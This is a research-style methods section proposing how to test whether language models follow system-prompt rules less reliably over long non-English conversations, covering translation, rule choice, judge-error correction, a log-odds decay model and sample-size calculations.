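### Reminders, system prompts and system cards

No published study appears to measure directly whether refusal rates fall faster over long non-English conversations than over English ones. Singhania and colleagues come closest, but they don't report how often models refused at each turn. Marx and Dunaiski give only one result per conversation. *MAPS* (Hofman, Brokman and colleagues, 2025) found that AI agents were less secure outside English, but it scored whole tasks, as *SEATauBench* does.

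Other evidence suggests that models apply safety rules less reliably in longer conversations. *SafeMT* (2025) tested models that accept images as well as text and found that harmful replies became more common as the number of turns increased. Reminding the models of the safety policy during the conversation helped, as reminders did in the persona tests of Leins and colleagues.

AI companies test multi-turn safety before they release a model, and publish some of the results in documents called system cards. Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card* reports a shortened set of single-turn safety tests for Claude Opus 4.1, run only in English. The July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 also covers multi-turn conversations. Anthropic found that the model was about as safe as Opus 4.8 in these conversations and gave fewer poor replies in a new multi-turn test about elections.

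Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports a similar result. Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests, but gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. The card's summaries of these results compare each model with earlier ones and don't break down multi-turn results by language. Its table of contents lists languages only under capabilities.

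Both 2026 cards also report that safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, improved how the models handled harmful requests, in single replies and in conversations. Part of the protection on claude.ai therefore comes from text at the start of the conversation, which, unlike training, could lose influence as the conversation grows.

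## How to test for decay that depends on language

A study could settle whether instructions lose influence sooner in Hindi than in English by running the same 50-turn conversations in English, Hindi, and other languages, scoring compliance with each rule separately at every turn, and checking whether the gap between languages widens. Most of these methods already exist, but in separate studies.

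### Writing the conversations

*SEQUOR* is a good model for scripting the user's side of the conversation. Canaverde and colleagues wrote scripts for 200 invented people and reused them in seven settings to produce 1,400 conversations. A multilingual version could also use 200 scripts, ideally with some written in each tested language and translated into English. If all the scripts were written in English, only the English user would sound fully natural.

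Translators need to see the whole conversation. *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* localized each message with the English history and the earlier translations in view, which keeps names and references consistent. Small formatting changes matter too. In *Imperative Interference* (2026), the Mandarin version of one instruction put the word "prefer" in bold, and the model Haiku's adherence rose from 50% in English to 100% in Mandarin.

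Native speakers should then review the translations against an error limit set in advance. Nguyen and colleagues had reviewers check 167 to 254 pieces of text per language and count the errors that could change the correct action or result. Indonesian passed with 2 such errors in 254 pieces, against a limit of 7. But they ran their models on the uncorrected text. A new test should correct the translations before running the models.

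Some rules may still be impossible to follow in one language. Xu and colleagues kept an English task only if a strong model could satisfy every rule in at least one of eight attempts. The same filter would work here if researchers dropped a task from every language when it failed in one. The filtering model must not be one of the models under test. If researchers kept only the tasks that the tested model had passed at turn 1, its later scores would fall even without decay, because some of those passes would have been lucky.

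Most conversations are much shorter than 50 turns. *SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 142,808 publicly shared conversations in 95 languages, with an average of 4.62 turns and a median of 2. Results at turns 5 and 10 would therefore matter to more people than the result at turn 50, and the study should report all three.

The simplest simulated user is a fixed script, but it can't react when the model breaks a rule. A language model playing the user could react, but *SimulatorArena* (2025) reports that these simulated users are often too wordy and polite. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) found that they also tend to miss the friction that real users bring, which can make results look too good. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) examines the problem only in English, so simulated users could be less realistic in Thai without anyone having noticed.

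Two models in conversation can also start to echo each other. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, reduced this by relabelling the history before each message, so that each model's own messages were marked as its own and the other model's as a partner's. Human reviewers found no echoing afterwards. Even so, the main experiment should use scripts, with a smaller set of conversations in which native speakers play the user.

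### Choosing rules that work in every language

A program should be able to check most of the rules in every language. Good candidates include "never use bullet points", "write exactly three paragraphs" and "end with a question". Sentence counts are a poor choice because Thai doesn't normally mark the end of a sentence with a full stop. A ban on commas works only if the program also looks for Chinese and Arabic commas. The test has to leave out rules that exist in only one language, like those Dussolle and colleagues wrote for Japanese.

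No type of rule should dominate. In Multi-IF, the two types about how a reply starts or ends account for 2,778 of roughly 15,600 rules (18%), according to counts published by He and colleagues. An even draw from 30 types would give about 7%. That is enough of these rules for more than half of the conversations to contain one. A program that misjudged whether replies followed them in Russian could therefore explain all 11 points of excess decay there, but could not if the types were equally common. Xu and colleagues also found that a few types dominated after filtering, and they removed tasks to even out the mix.

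The number of different rules also matters, because the effect of language can vary so much between rules that a result from ten might not hold for another ten. In *Imperative Interference*, Gemini scored 0 on one instruction in English and 1 in Mandarin, while Haiku followed another perfectly in English but only 22% of the time in Spanish.

### Scoring every turn

Each reply needs separate scores, so that language drift isn't mistaken for forgetting. One program checks each rule, and another identifies the reply's language.

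Native speakers could rate the fluency of replies from turns 1, 10, 25 and 50, in random order and without seeing the turn number. They could also check a sample of the program's verdicts from the same turns to see whether it makes more errors later in the conversation.

A persona needs a different method. Luo and Laban ask the model questions about its character before the conversation starts and repeat them at intervals. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers, *E*, that represents its meaning, and they define drift at turn *t* as

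drift = 1 − cos(*E*(first answer), *E*(answer at turn *t*)).

Researchers should ask the questions in a copy of the conversation. Drift is close to zero when two answers have the same meaning. Since the software may represent Thai less precisely than English, native speakers should also rate some of the answers.

Some rules, such as keeping a snarky tone, need a model judge. The judge should see one reply at a time, because *AMEL* (2026) reports that the verdicts of 12 models shifted with the earlier messages in their context. The test also has to use the same judge throughout, because when Xu and colleagues graded the same English replies with three judges, a model's score varied by 7.1 points on average.

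Researchers can correct a judge's score if they know how often it is wrong. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the formula

adherence = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1),

where *p* is the share of replies the judge passes, *q*₁ is the share of good replies it passes, and *q*₀ is the share of bad replies it fails. People estimate *q*₁ and *q*₀ by grading a sample themselves.

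This test would require measuring the judge's error rates separately for each language and for early and late turns. Suppose true adherence in language L falls from 75% at turn 1 to 60% at turn 50. The judge fails 95% of bad replies at both turns, but it passes 95% of good replies at turn 1 and only 85% at turn 50. The uncorrected score falls by 19.5 points. With the right error rates for each turn, the correction formula recovers the true fall of 15 points. With error rates averaged across both turns, it gives a fall of 23 points, which is less accurate than the uncorrected score. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies the same principle to judges that choose between two answers, measuring and correcting their bias separately for each group.

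Correcting for the judge's errors also adds noise. Suppose people grade 100 good and 100 bad replies for each combination of language and turn, and the judge is right 95% of the time. Uncertainty in the judge's error rates alone would give excess decay a standard error of about 3.7 points, however many conversations the researchers ran. That is too large to detect an excess of 5 points, so the main result should come from rules that a program can check.

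### Four comparisons and a control

If excess decay is positive, the next question is why. Four comparisons would help separate the possible causes.

A test can compare a system prompt in English with one in the user's language. An English prompt takes up a smaller share of a Hindi conversation than a Hindi prompt would, so adherence to it may decay faster. However, models may follow English instructions more closely to begin with. In *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs*, Moon, Hwang and Jung (2026) gave models conflicting instructions in six languages and divided each score by the score without a conflict. Claude Sonnet kept 71% of its performance when the higher-priority instruction was in English, and at most 60% when it was in another language.

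They also found that 12 of 13 models did better when the two instructions were in different languages, by 3 points on average across all the models. By contrast, *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (2025) reports slightly lower accuracy with English system prompts than with prompts in the language of the question. Neither study followed a rule through a long conversation. To separate the effect of English from the effect of mixing languages, the test needs all four combinations of prompt and conversation language, including a Hindi prompt in an English conversation.

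Hindi usually takes more tokens than English to say the same thing, so researchers should plot adherence against both turns and tokens. If the decay is caused by the number of tokens since the instruction, Hindi and English curves that separate when plotted against turns should fall at the same rate when plotted against tokens. A stricter test would lengthen the earlier replies in some English conversations to match the Hindi token counts. If English adherence then fell as fast as Hindi adherence, length would be enough to explain the difference.

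In the main runs, the conversation includes the model's own earlier lapses, which it may copy. A second set of runs would replace all its earlier replies with ones that obey the rules, written in advance and checked by native speakers. If the extra decay in non-English conversations disappears in the second set, copying is the likely cause. If it remains, the model is failing to follow the rule even when every earlier reply obeys it.

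*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* describes controls that this comparison should borrow. The researchers replayed finished conversations with every earlier reply replaced by "Acknowledged", and final scores rose by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller set, they repeated the word until each replacement was as long as the original reply, and the gain barely changed (0.068 instead of 0.069), so it didn't come from shortening the history. They measured length by counting words separated by spaces. Thai and Chinese don't put spaces between words, so a multilingual test should count tokens instead.

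They also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of them, at least one replacement improved the outcome, although most replacements made no difference. A multilingual test could do the reverse by inserting a bulleted list at turn 10 and counting how many more follow in each language. Any such test also needs to replay conversations unchanged, since a model may do better on a second attempt by chance.

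Half of the conversations would have one rule throughout, and half would have three. If adherence to each rule falls equally fast in both halves, having more rules doesn't speed up decay.

All of these tests need a control without conversation history. For each scored turn, the model would receive the same rules and the same request in a new conversation. Harada and colleagues found that having more rules lowers adherence even in a single message, so a low score at turn 50 doesn't by itself show decay. The control also accounts for differences in difficulty between requests. Avoiding bullet points is harder when comparing two phones than when telling a story. If the phone question comes at turn 50, adherence could fall without any decay, but it would fall in the control too.

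### A model of decay

The results from all 50 turns can go into one equation. Odds are the chance that a reply follows a rule divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 80% adherence means odds of 4. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. For a given rule at a given turn:

log-odds of compliance = *a* + *b*(turn) + *c*(language) + *d*(turn × language) + item effect + conversation effect

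Language is 0 for English and 1 for language L. It's convenient to let turn run from 0 at the first turn to 1 at the fiftieth. The terms then have simple meanings:

- ***a*** is the starting level in English.
- ***b*** is the change in English over the whole conversation.
- ***c*** is the starting gap.
- ***d*** is the extra change in language L, and is the quantity we want. If it is negative, adherence decays faster in L.

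Suppose adherence falls from 80% to 65% in English and from 75% to 55% in L. Then *a* is 1.39, *b* is −0.77, *c* is −0.29 and *d* is −0.13.

The item effect accounts for rules and scripts that are harder in every language, and the conversation effect accounts for runs that go badly from the start. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) uses a similar model for chatbot safety, with separate effects for each conversation and each simulated person. The language gap and the rate of decay should also be free to vary between rules, because individual rules behaved so differently in *Imperative Interference*. The equation assumes a steady fall in log-odds, so researchers should check it against the actual curve. If most of the loss comes in the first ten turns, they would need a curve that levels off.

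The sign of *d* can disagree with excess decay in points, as in this invented example:

| | Turn 1 | Turn 50 | Fall (points) | Fall (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95% | 85% | 10 | 1.21 |
| Language L | 60% | 45% | 15 | 0.61 |

Adherence falls by 5 more points in L than in English, yet *d* is +0.60, which means slower decay in L, because log-odds change quickly near 100%. The share of broken rules triples in English, from 5% to 15%, but rises by less than half in L, from 40% to 55%.

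Both scales are valid. Percentage points show how many more replies will break a rule, which is what users notice. Log-odds are better for comparing languages that start at different levels. In the earlier example, if *d* were zero, L would still fall from 75% to 58%, a drop 1.8 points larger than English's. The study should name its main scale in advance and report results on both. The case for faster decay would be much stronger if both scales showed it.

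### How many conversations it takes

The number of conversations needed depends on how much each score varies by chance. If a model follows a rule with probability *p*, the variance of one score is *p*(1 − *p*). Excess decay combines four scores, and if they are independent, its variance is the sum of theirs.

| | Adherence | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| English, turn 1 | 80% | 0.1600 |
| English, turn 50 | 65% | 0.2275 |
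| Language L, turn 1 | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Language L, turn 50 | 55% | 0.2475 |
| **Total** | | **0.8225** |

The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. For that, the effect must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 times its standard error. The number of conversations needed in each language is therefore

*n* = 2.8² × 0.8225 / 0.05² ≈ 2,600

for an excess of 5 points. For 10 points, the denominator is four times as large and *n* is about 650.

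Existing tests are much smaller. With Multi-IF's average of about 560 conversations per language, the smallest excess we could reliably detect for one model is 2.8 × √(0.8225/560), or about 11 points. English has 900 conversations and the other languages have 470 to 545, which lowers the threshold to about 10 points. Averages over 14 models are less noisy, but they can't show whether a particular model has the problem. With the 200 conversations in a single *SEQUOR* setting, the smallest excess we could reliably detect is about 18 points.

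Pairing reduces the number. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing scores question by question, because some questions are hard for everyone and that shared difficulty cancels out. The variance of a difference between two scores is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance, which measures how far they rise and fall together. With equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance. (Miller's worked example says it falls by a third, but the formula gives a half.)

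This test needs a smaller sample if it pairs correlated scores. The first and last turns of a conversation share the same rule and script, so their scores can be paired. If those scores have a correlation of 0.3, the required sample size drops from 2,600 to about 1,800. Each conversation can also be paired with its translated twin. If the falls in score in the two languages also have a correlation of 0.3, the required sample size drops further, to about 1,300. These correlations are guesses, and a pilot study should measure them.

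Translating 1,300 different scripts would mean 65,000 user messages per language, far too many to review carefully. Translating 200 scripts (10,000 messages) and running each one with 13 different rules would be cheaper and give 2,600 conversations. Repeating each conversation also reduces variance. In Miller's example, answering every question twice cuts the variance by a third, and answering four times cuts it by half.

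Running more conversations can't make up for having too few rules. Suppose true excess decay varies between rules with a standard deviation of 10 points. A test with 30 rules could not reliably detect an average excess of 5 points across rules in general, however many conversations it used. A test with 60 rules and 2,600 paired conversations could just do so. Making the result hold for new rules would use up most of the conversations saved by pairing.

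The scores from 50 turns of one conversation aren't independent either. If they have a correlation of 0.2, their average is only as precise as the average of about five independent replies. Miller found that ignoring this kind of grouping made the standard error about a third of its correct size on a reading test, and just over half on a maths test with the same questions in several languages.

The figure of 2,600 is for excess decay in points. Detecting *d* is harder in this example because part of the 5-point excess comes from L's lower start. Using only the first and last turns, without pairing, would take about 9,200 conversations per language. Fitting all 50 turns should reduce that number a lot. If the fall were steady and lapses at different turns were otherwise unrelated, the number would drop almost ninefold, to about 1,100. But a model that breaks a rule at turn 20 is likely to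 break it again at turn 21, so the real saving would be smaller. The best way to settle on a number is to simulate the whole experiment using results from a pilot. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, includes a simpler simulation of this kind, in which the same items are difficult for both models.

Testing more languages also raises the risk of a false positive. With five languages and the simplest correction for this, the sample size needed for an unpaired comparison rises from 2,600 to about 3,800 per language.

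### Showing that there is no difference

A small study that finds no significant excess decay doesn't show that languages differ only in starting level, because it might have missed a real difference in decay. Researchers need to decide in advance what range of excess decay is too small to matter, and then show that the true value lies within it. If both languages really fell by 15 points, this would take about 2,800 unpaired conversations per language for a range of 5 points in either direction, and about 7,800 for a range of 3 points.

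*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses limits like these, along with a test on two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. A similar check here would compare two sets of English conversations as if they were in different languages. If it found excess decay, something would be wrong with the analysis. A second check would delete the rule from the history at turn 25 in some of the Hindi conversations. If the test missed the resulting fall in adherence, it wouldn't be sensitive enough to find one that occurred naturally.

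### What each view predicts

In the table, "corrected" scores are those that remain after native speakers have fixed the translations and measured the grading errors.

| Result | Decay is faster outside English | Only the starting level differs | Measurement error produces much of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap without any history, corrected | Any size | Clear | Small |
| Gap at turn 50, corrected | Wider than at turn 1 | About the same as at turn 1 | Small |
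| *d* with one rule, corrected | Negative | Close to zero | Close to zero |
| Effect of the corrections | Gap still widens | Starting gap remains | Most of the gap disappears |
| Three rules, each scored separately | Gap widens for each rule | Gap stays level for each rule | Gap shrinks after correction |
| Three rules, all-or-nothing score | Gap widens over the turns | Wider gap from turn 1 | Wider gap from turn 1, mostly gone after correction |

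The "about the same" and "stays level" entries are approximate because a language that starts lower can lose a point or two more even when *d* is zero. Correcting the scores could also reveal faster decay if the judges had been too lenient towards late replies in Hindi.

If *d* is negative, the four comparisons can narrow down the cause, and each cause suggests a different remedy. If adherence falls at the same rate per token in English and Hindi, a more efficient tokenizer should help. If the excess decay disappears with a clean history, developers could train models to recover from a lapse, or remove broken replies from the context. If adherence falls faster only when the system prompt is in English, developers could translate the prompt. If the excess remains after all of these changes, the most likely cause is too little training on long conversations in that language.

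The result could easily differ between languages. Spanish might show no excess decay, Russian might show it only because of grading errors, and Swahili might show it even after such errors are corrected. The study should therefore estimate *d* separately for each language and each model before averaging.
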